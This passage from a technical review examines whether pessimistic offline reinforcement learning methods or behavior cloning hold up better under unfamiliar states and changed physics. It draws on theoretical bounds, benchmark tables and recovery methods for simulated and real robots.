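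More varied data helped every method. Mediratta and colleagues kept the log at a million transitions but drew them from up to 100,000 levels instead of 200. Scores on new levels rose substantially, while scores on training levels barely changed. Collecting ten times as many transitions from the same 200 levels helped only slightly. This agrees with the motor-fault experiments, where the kind of log mattered more than the choice among pessimistic algorithms.

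To explain the ranking, Mediratta and colleagues suggested that offline reinforcement learning takes a "risk-averse approach" and avoids actions it did not encounter in training, while cloning picks the action from the most similar training state. But cloning is tied to the logged actions at least as closely as CQL or IQL, so if avoiding unrecorded actions caused the poor scores, cloning should have scored worst. A likelier cause is that learning values across 200 different levels is hard, and that errors in those values made the policies worse.

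The 2026 study therefore leaves the result largely unchanged but gives a reason to doubt that too much pessimism caused it. It suggests that uneven data may instead have made the learners pessimistic in inconsistent ways, though nobody has shown that this happened in Procgen. *Towards Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang et al., 2024) also proves that offline learners designed for unseen environments can find near-optimal policies there, so the poor results aren't inherent to learning offline.

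Newer methods have also improved on the 2023 results. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains a policy inside a learned model of the games, choosing the most informative imagined levels during training. The method outperformed existing offline reinforcement learning algorithms on new levels in all seven Procgen games tested. Cloning averaged 5.3 in CoinRun and 2.1 in Heist, while the expert policies behind the 2023 logs averaged 9.6 and 8.0.

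### When pessimistic learners beat cloning

Earlier work had found conditions that favor the pessimistic learner. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared theoretical limits on how far each policy can fall short of the best one. They assume that the return of an episode is at most 1, as in tasks that pay only for success. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits are

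$$\underbrace{\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|\mathcal S|H}{N}}_{\text{cloning}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}}_{\text{pessimistic learner}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $N$ is the number of logged transitions and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of the task. $C^*$ measures the mismatch between the log and the best policy. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under the best policy to its frequency in the log, so it equals 1 when the best policy produced the log.

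With 1,000 states, $H=100$ and 100 million transitions from a perfect log ($C^*=1$), the upper limit on loss is 0.001 for cloning and 0.033 for the pessimistic learner. If $C^*$ rises to 1.01, cloning's limit rises to 0.501, while the pessimistic learner's stays at 0.033. More data would not bring cloning's limit below 0.5, because cloning would still copy the behavior policy's mistakes. These are worst-case limits, and a cloned policy can lose much less.

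Kumar and colleagues prove that when the log is perfect, no offline learner can beat cloning in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. All of the loss comes from states missing from the log, where their analysis treats both learners as acting at random. So the theory gives pessimism no advantage in the unfamiliar states that a weak motor or a stiff joint leads to.

The pessimistic learner can still outperform cloning with near-expert data if the task has few *critical states*, meaning states where only a few actions are good. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, and the pessimistic learner can use the rewards to learn which are good enough, while cloning tries to copy the exact route in the log. The two do about equally well at a narrow doorway, where the exact action matters. Every state is critical when walking along a cliff, since one wrong step anywhere is fatal.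 A hopper is probably somewhere between the room and the cliff, and changed physics could turn a posture where many actions work into a critical state.

Their experiments used CQL, of which Kumar is also the lead author. These are success rates on three robot manipulation tasks, with equal amounts of data:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
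|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Most of the gain came from the noisy data. In the last row, switching from cloning to tuned CQL added 9 points, and training on the noisy data added another 62. The table doesn't include a cloned policy trained on the noisy data, so we can't tell how much cloning would have gained from it.

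The results with expert data were less one-sided on the other tasks. Tuned CQL scored higher than cloning at hammering with a robotic hand (78.1% against 71.0%) but lower at opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%). In the largest maze, cloning succeeded 4.8% of the time and CQL never did. Without tuning, CQL was usually worse than cloning, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

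Outside the benchmarks, cloning can do far worse than IQL when the log contains a lot of poor behavior. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), IQL averaged 92.0 across several operating scenarios, including startup, while cloning averaged 39.5 because it often copied the bad behavior. The scenarios differed in what the controller had to do, so this wasn't a test of changed physics either.

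### Why noisy data may teach corrections

An expert hopper's log contains few mistakes and therefore few corrections. Adding random errors to the expert's commands sometimes makes the hopper tip forward, and the log then records what the expert did next and whether it worked. Value learning gives higher values to commands that led back to steady hopping than to commands that led to a fall.

Cloning trains on the same corrections but doesn't use rewards to separate them from the errors. Suppose the right command in some posture is 0.4, and in 30% of steps the controller instead picks a random command between −1 and 1. Cloning with a squared error learns the average logged command, $0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0=0.28$, so its commands are 30% too weak, as if the motors had lost strength. If the errors are instead small and centered on the expert's command, they average out, and cloning should learn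 the corrections too. The benefit of rewards therefore depends on the kind of noise.

Some of this could carry over to changed physics. At 80% motor strength, a command of 0.4 has the effect of 0.32, the same as an error of −0.08, which a noisy log might contain. The weak hopper would then land in postures that the log covers, and a policy that had learned to push harder from a low posture would partly compensate. But random errors tend to cancel over several steps, while a weak motor falls short every time, so it can carry the hopper beyond the states in a noisy log.

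### How far new levels inform changed physics

A new Procgen level and a stiff joint both change the dynamics, and the theory can describe both as a new *context*. But the walls and enemies of a new level are visible on the screen, so a policy that interprets the image correctly could choose the right action. The hopper's policy cannot observe joint stiffness, so even perfect generalization across visible differences would not help with a stiff joint.

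The results on new levels are therefore more informative about brief pushes, since being pushed into an unfamiliar posture is like starting in an unfamiliar part of a game. Tests with new starting positions resemble a push even more closely. In a small grid world, Kumar and colleagues found that cloning did best when the starting positions matched those in the log, but pessimistic learners did much better when they differed. In a medium-sized maze where the expert log had varied starting positions, tuned CQL reached the goal in 67.0% of trials and cloning in 55.2%.

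Tests on new levels and starting positions give little information about lasting changes, which also alter what familiar actions do in familiar states.

### Tests with altered bodies and gravity

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends behavior cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. Few studies of robustness to altered physics include it, and the most direct test is the small experiment in *GEM* with scaled body masses. GEM trains much as IQL does but is also pessimistic when it acts. At each step, it scores about a thousand candidate actions by averaging several value estimates for each, subtracting a penalty when the estimates disagree, and adding a bonus for resembling logged actions.

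The researchers ran GEM and a cloned policy without retraining either. They published the results only as curves averaged over each group of tasks, without numbers, so it is hard to tell how either method did on any one robot. Both methods scored near zero in the maze tasks with a simulated ant, and the researchers consider that test uninformative. Even clear results would not isolate the effect of pessimism in training, because GEM also chooses its actions differently from a cloned policy.

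Older tests show that cloning can cope with some changes, but they leave out pessimistic learners. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (2019) used demonstrations from normal ants and swimmers to train policies for six altered bodies, which were heavier, lighter or had different limb lengths. Cloning did reasonably well on four, though it moved less efficiently, and failed on the heavy ant and the ant with altered legs. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) tested several imitation methods at 50% to 150% of normal gravity and found the hopper much more sensitive than the ant. The choice of robot alone could therefore explain a difference between two studies' results.

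Recent benchmarks contain many results for IQL and TD3+BC under altered gravity, but they give the learner some data from the changed environment. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) follows this design, as does *MOBODY* (2025), which reports these normalized scores for the half-cheetah:

| Gravity | IQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|
| × 0.1 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
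| × 0.5 | 44.2 | 6.4 |
| × 2 | 31.3 | 29.3 |
| × 5 | 44.0 | 73.8 |

IQL is far ahead at half gravity and far behind at five times normal gravity, though its score at the higher gravity varied widely between the three training runs. A study that tested only one of these settings could have found either algorithm more robust, depending on the setting. *MOBODY* doesn't report results for a cloned policy.

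In the same kind of benchmark, data from the nominal environment can help or hurt. *RIFT* (2026) reports that IQL scored 0.6 on the half-cheetah when it trained only on data collected under the changed gravity, and 39.6 when it also had the nominal log. On the ant, adding the nominal log lowered the score from 32.0 to 10.2. The ant's nominal log probably supported actions that no longer worked, and IQL could not detect this. A policy trained without data from the changed environment has only a nominal log to learn from.

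Nobody appears to have published a sweep of CQL's or TD3+BC's $\alpha$ under changed physics. Such a sweep would show what happens along the scale from loose pessimism to cloning. GEM would make a similar test easy, since an engineer can change the weights on its pessimism after training, but its experiments varied them only under normal physics. In those experiments, removing the bonus for logged actions lowered the average score from 76.9 to 65.3, and removing the penalty for disagreement instead lowered it to 74.8.

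Sweeps in the nominal environment show that the best setting depends heavily on the task and the log. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) got better results from TD3+BC with $\alpha=0.2$, which is much closer to cloning than the default of 2.5. For CQL, where a larger $\alpha$ means more pessimism, *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) tried values from 0.5 to 20 on a cheetah robot controlled from images. The chosen values were 0.5 for random and mixed data, 10 for medium, 1 for medium-expert and 20 for expert. A sweep under changed physics would therefore need to cover several logs and report nominal returns too, since otherwise a badly tuned policy could be mistaken for a fragile one.

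## Does narrow data leave a policy unable to recover?

A policy trained on narrow data can do its task well and still fail after a modest push. How badly it fails depends on how its network extrapolates. Cloned policies have the same weakness, so the data is a likelier main cause than pessimism. The mechanism has five steps:

1. A skilled controller rarely strays, so its log covers a thin band of states around its usual path.
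2. The log contains few corrections, because the controller had little to correct.
3. Changed physics or a push carries the learned policy out of that band.
4. The policy has no training targets out there, so its actions are guesses.
5. A bad guess carries the robot further from the log, where the next guess is likely to be worse.

The last step is called *compounding error*. It can happen even when the physics stays the same, because small imitation errors can also take a policy off course.

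### A robot with one number

Suppose $x$ measures how far a robot has strayed from its path, $u$ is its action, and

$$x' = 1.2x + u.$$

Without control, the deviation grows by 20% per step. The expert plays $u=-0.7x$, which gives $x'=0.5x$, so every deviation halves.

The log covers deviations up to 0.1, where the expert's action is at most 0.07 in size. If the learned policy copies the expert perfectly in that range and applies a constant 0.07 against any larger deviation, then a deviation $x$ above 0.1 becomes $1.2x-0.07$ at the next step. This is smaller than $x$ only if $x$ is below 0.35. From 0.3, the policy takes nine steps to return to the recorded range, while the expert takes two. From 0.4, the deviation under the learned policy grows to 0.66 after ten steps and 2.27 after twenty.

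Now let the physics change so that the factor 1.2 becomes 1.5. Inside the recorded range, $x'=0.8x$, so deviations still shrink and an ordinary run may look fine. Outside it, the policy recovers only from deviations below 0.14. In general, if the factor is $a$ and the policy's largest action is $m$, the limit is $m/(a-1)$. A log that covers deviations up to 0.5 raises $m$ from 0.07 to 0.35:

| Largest deviation in the log | Recovery limit, factor 1.2 | Recovery limit, factor 1.5 |
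|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.7 |

The expert's rule would bring the robot back from any deviation under either physics, so these limits come entirely from what is missing from the log.

A lasting change can also take the robot past the limit without a large push. Suppose a random disturbance of up to 0.05 hits the robot at every step. Under the old physics, the deviation never exceeds 0.1, because $0.5\times0.1+0.05=0.1$, which could be why the log ends there. With the factor at 1.5, four full disturbances in the same direction take the robot from 0 to 0.05, 0.09, 0.122 and then 0.163, which is past the limit of 0.14. Under a policy trained on the wider log, the robot's deviation would never exceed 0.25, which is well inside the range of that log.

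This result depends on the assumption of flat extrapolation. If the network continued the expert's line, the policy would recover from anywhere, even with the narrow log. If the network's output fell to the log's average action, which is zero here, the policy would never return from beyond 0.1. Small ReLU networks tend to continue the line, but the action still becomes flat once the motor reaches its torque limit.

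### How mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a clone's losses can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose an episode has $H$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the clone picks a different action from the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the expert visits. Then the clone's total cost $J(\hat\pi)$ satisfies

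$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+H^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's cost. The clone has $H$ chances to make its first mistake, and after it the clone may stay lost for up to $H$ more steps. With 1,000 steps and one mistake in 10,000, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, a tenth of the largest possible total.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The engineer runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states it reaches, adds the answers to the data and retrains, many times over. If the policy's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the states that it visits itself, the bound becomes

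$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uH\varepsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over after it. If $u$ is 20, the extra cost in the same example is at most 2.

The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover. A hopper that has tipped too far will fall whoever controls it, so $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left in the episode, and the improvement disappears. The linear bound also requires an expert who is available to answer questions. PPO and SAC learn from rewards alone, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly.

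The quadratic bound matters for offline reinforcement learning because better value estimates in logged states can't remove it. Levine and colleagues assume that the log includes the optimal action for every state in it, which is more than a real log provides. The guarantee is still quadratic because the policy's low error rate holds only in states like the logged ones.

These are worst cases, and later work found that the gap between offline and online imitation is often smaller. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that a clone's losses can be limited to linear growth with the length of the episode, even without queries to the expert. The proof assumes a deterministic expert, a single network for all time steps that can represent the expert exactly, and a training loss that rewards giving high probability to the expert's actions. When they cloned a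 simulated two-legged walker, the clone's normalized loss didn't grow with episode length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had already shown that in the worst case, access to the expert gives no improvement over cloning.

### Why torques are harder to copy

Motor commands are continuous, so a clone almost never matches the expert's exactly, and counting mismatches is useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) instead measured how far off the actions were, and found a much worse worst case. They constructed tasks in which the error during a run of $H$ steps is at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times the error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

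This holds even when disturbances die out on their own, as long as the learned policy is smooth and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. If the system can be unstable, as a hopper is, no type of policy avoids the exponential growth. The result covers any algorithm that learns from expert data alone. Simchowitz and colleagues explicitly include offline reinforcement learning, citing the papers that introduced CQL and IQL.

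Their proof is also relevant to changed physics. It uses two systems, each with an expert that stabilizes that system but destabilizes the other, and the log is too small to reveal which system produced it. For a one-dimensional example of such an expert, take the system $x'=0.6x+u$, where $x'$ is the next state. The controller $u=-1.2x$ gives $x'=-0.6x$, so the state shrinks. If the 0.6 becomes −0.6, the same controller gives $x'=-1.8x$, and the state grows. A perfect copy of an expert can therefore fail after a large enough change in physics, and narrow data adds further errors.

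More varied data removes the problem in theory. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding random noise to the expert's actions during collection can provide this spread. On the half-cheetah, enough noise improved cloning about as much as methods that query the expert repeatedly.

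They also point out that pure expert data gets the best possible score on the usual theoretical measures of coverage. For example, the mismatch $C^*$ in Kumar and colleagues' bounds equals 1, its best possible value, for a perfect log. By that measure, the narrow log in the one-number example has complete coverage, even though it contains no data on deviations above 0.1.

### Evidence from offline learners

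In the most relevant experiments on offline learners, Park and colleagues (2024) investigated whether poor value estimates were what limited these learners' performance. One set of experiments separately varied the amount of data for learning values and the amount for turning those values into a policy. Across eight environments and 15,488 training runs, the method for deriving the policy often mattered more than the method for learning values. On a walking robot with exploratory data, replacing IQL's weighted imitation with a rule like TD3+BC's, while still using IQL's values, raised the average score from 99 to 191. In a large maze with sparse rewards, however, value learning mattered more.

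In their fine-tuning experiment, where online training often reduced IQL's errors only in the states that the policy itself reached, they measured the error of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is a strong pre-trained expert. They also took this average over held-out states from the same log, and in many tasks it stayed flat there too. That rules out simple memorization: the policies were already about as accurate on new samples from the log as they were going to get.

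Park and colleagues then collected logs from experts whose actions had different amounts of noise. In an ant maze and a pen-turning task for a robotic hand, IQL generally did better with noisier data even though the noise made the logged actions worse, which agrees with the theory that spread in the data matters.

Another of their tests used behavior cloning, which involves neither rewards nor pessimism. They trained two clones with the same information about the ant's position, expressed in different coordinate systems. The clones had nearly identical errors on training and held-out states, but one was much more accurate in the states it reached itself, and it performed much better. The choice of coordinates alone can therefore affect how well a policy copes with states that its logged data doesn't cover.

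The error measure penalizes a policy for choosing a good action that differs from the expert's. All of these tests also used unchanged physics. Nobody appears to have repeated the error measurements, but Weltevrede and colleagues' 2026 arm experiments are consistent with the same explanation, since CQL and IQL did much worse away from the position in their logged data. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) also keeps value learning fixed and studies how to improve the policy, but it doesn't address whether unfamiliar states are the main limit on performance.

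### Starting robots off course

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, tested recovery directly by starting robots partway through a task that had already gone wrong. Their benchmark has 2,000 such scenarios, split evenly between two simulated manipulation platforms, RoboTwin and LIBERO. A robot may have dropped an object, approached the wrong one or knocked something out of place. The benchmark replays the actions that led to the error, and then the policy has to finish the original task.

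These are success rates on LIBERO, from normal starts and from the 200 off-course scenarios reserved for testing:

| Policy | Normal start | Off-course start |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |

The policy that scored best from normal starts ranked fourth when it was off course, so success from a normal start is a poor guide to how well a policy recovers.

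The size of the drop depends partly on how Li and colleagues chose the scenarios. Some came from runs in which a policy failed on its own. For others, the researchers added large random errors to the robot's movements during the first 150 steps, or had a person steer it into trouble. Three annotators marked the point after which each run never recovered, and discarded slips that the policy later corrected. Four policies then tried each scenario five times, and the researchers kept it only if 2 to 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. This selection removed the easiest and the nearly hopeless cases, so 48% isn't the chance that UnifoLM recovers from an ordinary slip.

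Most of the remaining scenarios were solvable, since picking the most successful of the six policies for each LIBERO scenario in hindsight gives an average success rate of 91.80%. When π0.5 started 30 steps earlier, before the deviation had fully built up, its success rate rose from 64.4% to 74.0%, as one would expect if errors compound.

On RoboTwin, policies were worst at recovering from their own failures. The four policies that supplied scenarios recovered in 15–20% of their own, while the best alternative policy recovered in 58–70% of the same scenarios. A likely reason is that the weakness that caused the failure is still present during recovery. A policy that misjudges where a handle is will probably misjudge it again when it retries from the same spot.

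Selection also contributes to this gap, because each group of scenarios consists of the known weak spots of one policy, the source policy, and leaves out those of the others. The screening rule widens the gap further, because a scenario in which the source policy never succeeds is kept only if the other policies do succeed. On LIBERO, where the groups contain 5 to 16 scenarios, the source policy did worst in only two of four groups.

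Li and colleagues also compared recovery rates with published scores on LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as the camera angle, lighting, object layout or robot pose before the task starts. Of four policies, Fast-WAM had the lowest LIBERO-Plus score, 51.5%, but the second-highest recovery rate. Cosmos-Policy scored 82.2% on LIBERO-Plus but only 52.10% on recovery. These results weaken the case for using new starting conditions to test how well a policy would recover from a push.

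These policies are large pre-trained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and they are closer to behavior cloning than to CQL-type learners. The benchmark also kept the physics the same throughout, so it provides evidence about recovery from unfamiliar states but not about the added effect of pessimism or a stiff joint.

### What pessimism adds

If pessimism caused the gap, cloning should avoid it, but a cloned policy has no more information about unfamiliar states than CQL does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* groups cloning with BCQ and TD3+BC because all three keep the policy close to the one that produced the data. In the motor-fault tests, the same pessimistic learners held up much better with medium data than with expert data. This suggests that the data matters more than pessimism.

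Pessimism helps a policy stay near the logged data in the nominal environment. Levine and colleagues note that limiting how far the policy's actions differ from the behavior policy's also limits how far its states can drift. If the two policies choose differently with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the chance that they have diverged after $t$ steps is at most $t\varepsilon$. This assumes that each action still has the same effect as when the data was logged. If a motor is weaker, a policy can take the logged action and still leave the logged states.

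Pessimism can also make corrections too small, as the one-number robot shows. If the reward depends only on how close $x$ is to zero, the best action is $u=-1.2x$, which removes the deviation in one step. At $x=0.1$ the best action is therefore −0.12, but the log contains only −0.07. Suppose an unrestrained learner guesses the values correctly and chooses −0.12 at $x=0.1$ and at every larger $x$. It then recovers from deviations up to 0.6 under the old physics and 0.24 under the new. The learner that keeps to the log recovers from deviations up to 0.35 and 0.14, respectively.

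But an offline learner has no evidence about the untried action. If it wrongly overrates an action of +0.05 at $x=0.1$, it will push the robot to 0.17, and if it keeps playing +0.05 beyond that, the robot never returns. Pessimism gives up the possible gain to avoid this outcome. With a narrow log, the learner can't tell which of the two cases it is in. Pessimism can therefore either widen or narrow the range of recovery, depending on errors that only more data would reveal.

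### Online policies have narrow paths too

One objection is that policies trained online also end up visiting a narrow range of states. The D4RL expert logs record finished SAC policies, so a SAC policy and its clone should pass through nearly the same states. If visiting a narrow range of states made policies fragile, both should be fragile.

The difference comes from each policy's training data. SAC visited many other states before it reached its final gait, and it kept choosing actions partly at random until training ended. That randomness resembles the noise that Zhang and colleagues add to an expert's actions, so even late in training SAC's data included small corrections. A clone of the finished policy learns only from whatever corrections the recording contains.

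This advantage may fade as training continues. Falls become rarer as the policy improves, PPO discards its old experience, and SAC's replay buffer is often limited in size. Training then no longer forces the network to retain a recovery it learned early on.

In the fine-tuning experiment by Park and colleagues, training online made policies more accurate in the states they reached, which favors the online learner. But the physics was unchanged, and those states may be much closer to the usual path than the states after a hard push. The motor-fault results were mixed. Under the faults found by search, online half-cheetahs held up far better than offline ones trained on expert data, but hoppers of both kinds fell early.

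The reply may be right for the hopper, whose online policies may have forgotten how to recover or never learned. Alternatively, the faults may have put the hopper into postures from which no controller could have saved it. Testing a finished SAC policy and its clone from the same postures, including some from which recovery is known to be possible, would help distinguish these explanations.

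## Can a policy learn to recover from a fixed dataset?

A policy can learn some recovery behavior from a fixed dataset. Several methods train it to return to logged states from slightly altered ones, and in tests with brief disturbances the resulting policies lose much less performance than CQL policies. But these methods derive the recovery actions from the nominal physics, so they are better suited to brief pushes than to lasting changes in the physics.

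### The common recipe

A skilled controller's log contains few corrections, so these methods invent off-course states and work out corrections for them:

1. Take a logged state $s$ and add a little random noise to get an off-course state $\hat s$.
2. Feed $\hat s$ to the policy to get an action.
3. Predict the next state with a dynamics model, a network trained on the log.
4. Adjust the policy so that the predicted state moves closer to states in the log.

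For the one-number robot, with $x'=1.2x+u$, this can widen the range of deviations the policy recovers from. The robot's narrow log covers deviations up to 0.1 and actions up to 0.07 in size, and the policy trained on it recovers only from deviations below 0.35. Suppose noise turns a logged deviation of 0.1 into 0.15. The logged next state was 0.05, and getting there from 0.15 takes an action of $0.05-1.2\times0.15=-0.13$, which is larger in size than any in the log. If the policy learns this action and holds it for larger deviations, it recovers from any deviation below 0.65.

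The calculation assumes that the dynamics model is accurate at a deviation of 0.15, which the log doesn't contain. The model has to extrapolate too, and its errors become errors in the correction.

### Which state to return to

The earliest of these methods is state deviation correction, or SDC, from Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. SDC maximizes the policy's Q-value subject to

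$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[\mathrm{MMD}\big(M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s)),\,U(s)\big)\big]\le\eta.$$

$M$ is the dynamics model, and $U$ is a second network that predicts where the behavior policy would have gone from the original state $s$. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two sets of samples are, and $\eta$, set to 0.05, is the gap SDC allows. SDC still trains the Q-function with CQL's penalty, so it adds recovery to a learner that remains pessimistic.

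*Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) presents OSR (out-of-sample state recovery). OSR uses an *inverse dynamics model*, which takes two states and predicts the action that leads from the first to the second. For each off-course state $\hat s$, the policy learns to imitate the action that the model predicts will lead to the logged next state $s'$. OSR therefore avoids predicting next states, which is difficult when a state has many dimensions. The main version of OSR also keeps CQL's penalty.

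However, half of the inverse model's training records are false, because they replace $s$ with $\hat s$ but keep the original action and next state. For the one-number robot, such a record pairs a move from 0.15 to 0.05 with the action −0.07, which would actually lead from 0.15 to 0.11. The policy then learns −0.07 at 0.15 instead of −0.13. The altered logs that Ayabe and colleagues tried are false in much the same way, but OSR's noise is small enough to limit the damage.

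OSR may therefore work partly as behavior cloning with noisy inputs. In the nominal environment, CQL trained on the half-cheetah's medium-expert data scored 62.4 alone, 91.8 with a cloning term that used noisy states, and 94.7 as part of OSR, so most of the gain didn't need an inverse model.

SDC and OSR both aim for whatever state came next in the log, even if the robot was in the middle of a fall. Mao and colleagues' 2024 method, SCAS, favors logged transitions that lead somewhere better. Its correction term, which the policy maximizes, is

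$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim D,\;\hat s\sim\mathcal N(s,\sigma^2)}\Big[e^{\alpha\,(V(s')-V(s))}\,\log M\big(s'\,|\,\hat s,\pi(\hat s)\big)\Big].$$

The logarithm is large when, according to the dynamics model, the policy's action in $\hat s$ is likely to lead to the logged next state $s'$. The exponential weights each transition by how much it raised the state's value. Its main factor is $e^{\alpha V(s')}$, and dividing by $e^{\alpha V(s)}$ keeps the numbers manageable. With the default $\alpha=5$, a transition that raises the value by 0.5 gets a weight of about 12, and one that lowers it by 0.5 gets 0.08. At $\alpha=0$, all transitions count equally. Another setting, $\lambda$, divides the policy's objective between this term and the Q-value, with a default weight of 0.25 on this term.

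SCAS needs no CQL penalty because its correction term is itself pessimistic. Mao and colleagues prove that, without noise and with deterministic physics, the best policy for this term in a logged state is

$$\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)\,e^{\alpha V(s')},$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. An action that never occurs in the log at that state gets probability zero. Their experiments agree with this. Without CQL's penalty, the Q-values of SDC and OSR diverged early in training, while those of SCAS stayed close to the returns that its policy really earned.

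### Recovery while acting

SDC, OSR and SCAS all build recovery into the policy during training. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, instead add it to a cloned policy at the moment of acting. Their controller for a real robot arm computes

$$\tilde\pi(s)=w(s)\,\pi(s)+(1-w(s))\,\pi_R(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the clone and $\pi_R$ is a recovery policy. The weight $w(s)$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the estimated density of the demonstrations around the current state. In familiar states the clone does most of the steering, and in unfamiliar ones the recovery policy takes over.

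The recovery policy moves the arm in whatever direction the density rises fastest. To find that direction from camera images, Reichlin and colleagues train an encoder $E$ that turns each image into a point in three-dimensional space, so that an action $a$ shifts the point by exactly $a$:

$$E(s')=E(s)+a.$$

The density's gradient at that point is then a movement the arm can carry out. The encoder needed only six recorded trajectories, 1,741 steps in all. In tests where the arm had to manipulate a small cylinder, the combined controller succeeded more often than the clone alone. It could also finish the task after someone pushed the arm off course.

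Following the density gradient back to the data gets harder from far away, because the density there is nearly flat. For a single bell-shaped cluster of demonstrations, the gradient is about 450 times smaller at four standard deviations from the center than at one, so the recovery command almost vanishes when the arm most needs correcting. The gradient of the log density, however, keeps growing with distance from such a cluster. *CDSA* (2024) follows that gradient and uses an inverse dynamics model to turn the desired change of state into an action.

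### Do corrected policies stay near the data?

In Mao and colleagues' half-cheetah test, the CQL and TD3+BC policies reached states outside the dataset, while the SCAS policy stayed almost entirely within it and visited few low-value states. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar contrast on the same data in 2022. Policies from CQL and from BEAR, an older method that restricts actions to those the dataset supports, moved outside the dataset's states, while SDC's policy did so only slightly.

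Both groups compared the states using t-SNE, which projects high-dimensional data onto a two-dimensional map. It tends to keep neighbors together but distorts distances, so the maps are reasonable evidence that a policy reached states outside the dataset but poor evidence of how far those states were from the data.

Tests that start a robot outside its data are easier to interpret. Mao and colleagues took a simple maze in which a point moves around a 3-by-5 rectangle, removed every logged transition through one quarter of the map, and started each test inside the missing quarter. These are averages over five training runs:

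| Method | Steps to leave the missing region | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 84.7 | 38.5 |
| CQL | 63.8 | 41.2 |
| TD3+BC | 58.0 | 63.9 |
| MOPO | 50.6 | 110.1 |
| IQL | 37.7 | 335.0 |
| SCAS | 22.8 | 571.9 |

(MOPO trains partly on outcomes from a learned dynamics model and lowers rewards where the model is uncertain.)

On average, CQL, TD3+BC and IQL all left the region sooner than cloning did, which is some evidence against the idea that pessimism makes policies worse at recovering. The evidence is firm only for IQL, because the results for CQL, TD3+BC and cloning varied greatly between runs. Recovery is also easy for a point in a maze, because it can't fall over and a wrong move only wastes time.

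### Tests with brief disturbances

Jiang and colleagues tested walking robots by interrupting the policy with 5, 10 or 20 steps of random actions, meant to imitate a knock from outside. All policies trained on medium-expert data. These are the scores after 20 steps, with retention in brackets:

| Robot | CQL | SDC | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 42.1 (67%) | 83.3 (82%) | 91.7 (97%) |
| Hopper | 54.4 (49%) | 89.2 (79%) | 106.1 (94%) |
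| Walker2d (two legs) | 52.0 (53%) | 95.6 (91%) | 110.1 (96%) |

All three methods use CQL's penalty, so pessimism about actions is compatible with good recovery, but CQL alone doesn't teach a policy to recover. The table doesn't prove that the corrections made the difference, because OSR also works partly like cloning. A CQL policy with a plain cloning term would have been a useful control.

The retention figures are uncertain because CQL's nominal scores match those in the SDC paper and may not come from the policies used in the knock test. The published 47.3% loss for CQL on Walker2d after five random steps is also an error, since the published scores imply about 18%. Comparing scores within the knock test avoids the first problem. On Hopper, CQL scored 110.4 after five random steps, 97.3 after ten and 54.4 after twenty, while OSR scored 111.4, 109.2 and 106.1.

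It is also unclear how strongly the random actions disturbed the robot. Jiang and colleagues give them a magnitude of 0.001, on motors whose commands range from −1 to 1. If the random actions were added to the policy's commands, they could hardly have knocked a robot over. If they replaced the commands, they in effect switched the motors off, leaving a hopper limp for up to 0.16 seconds.

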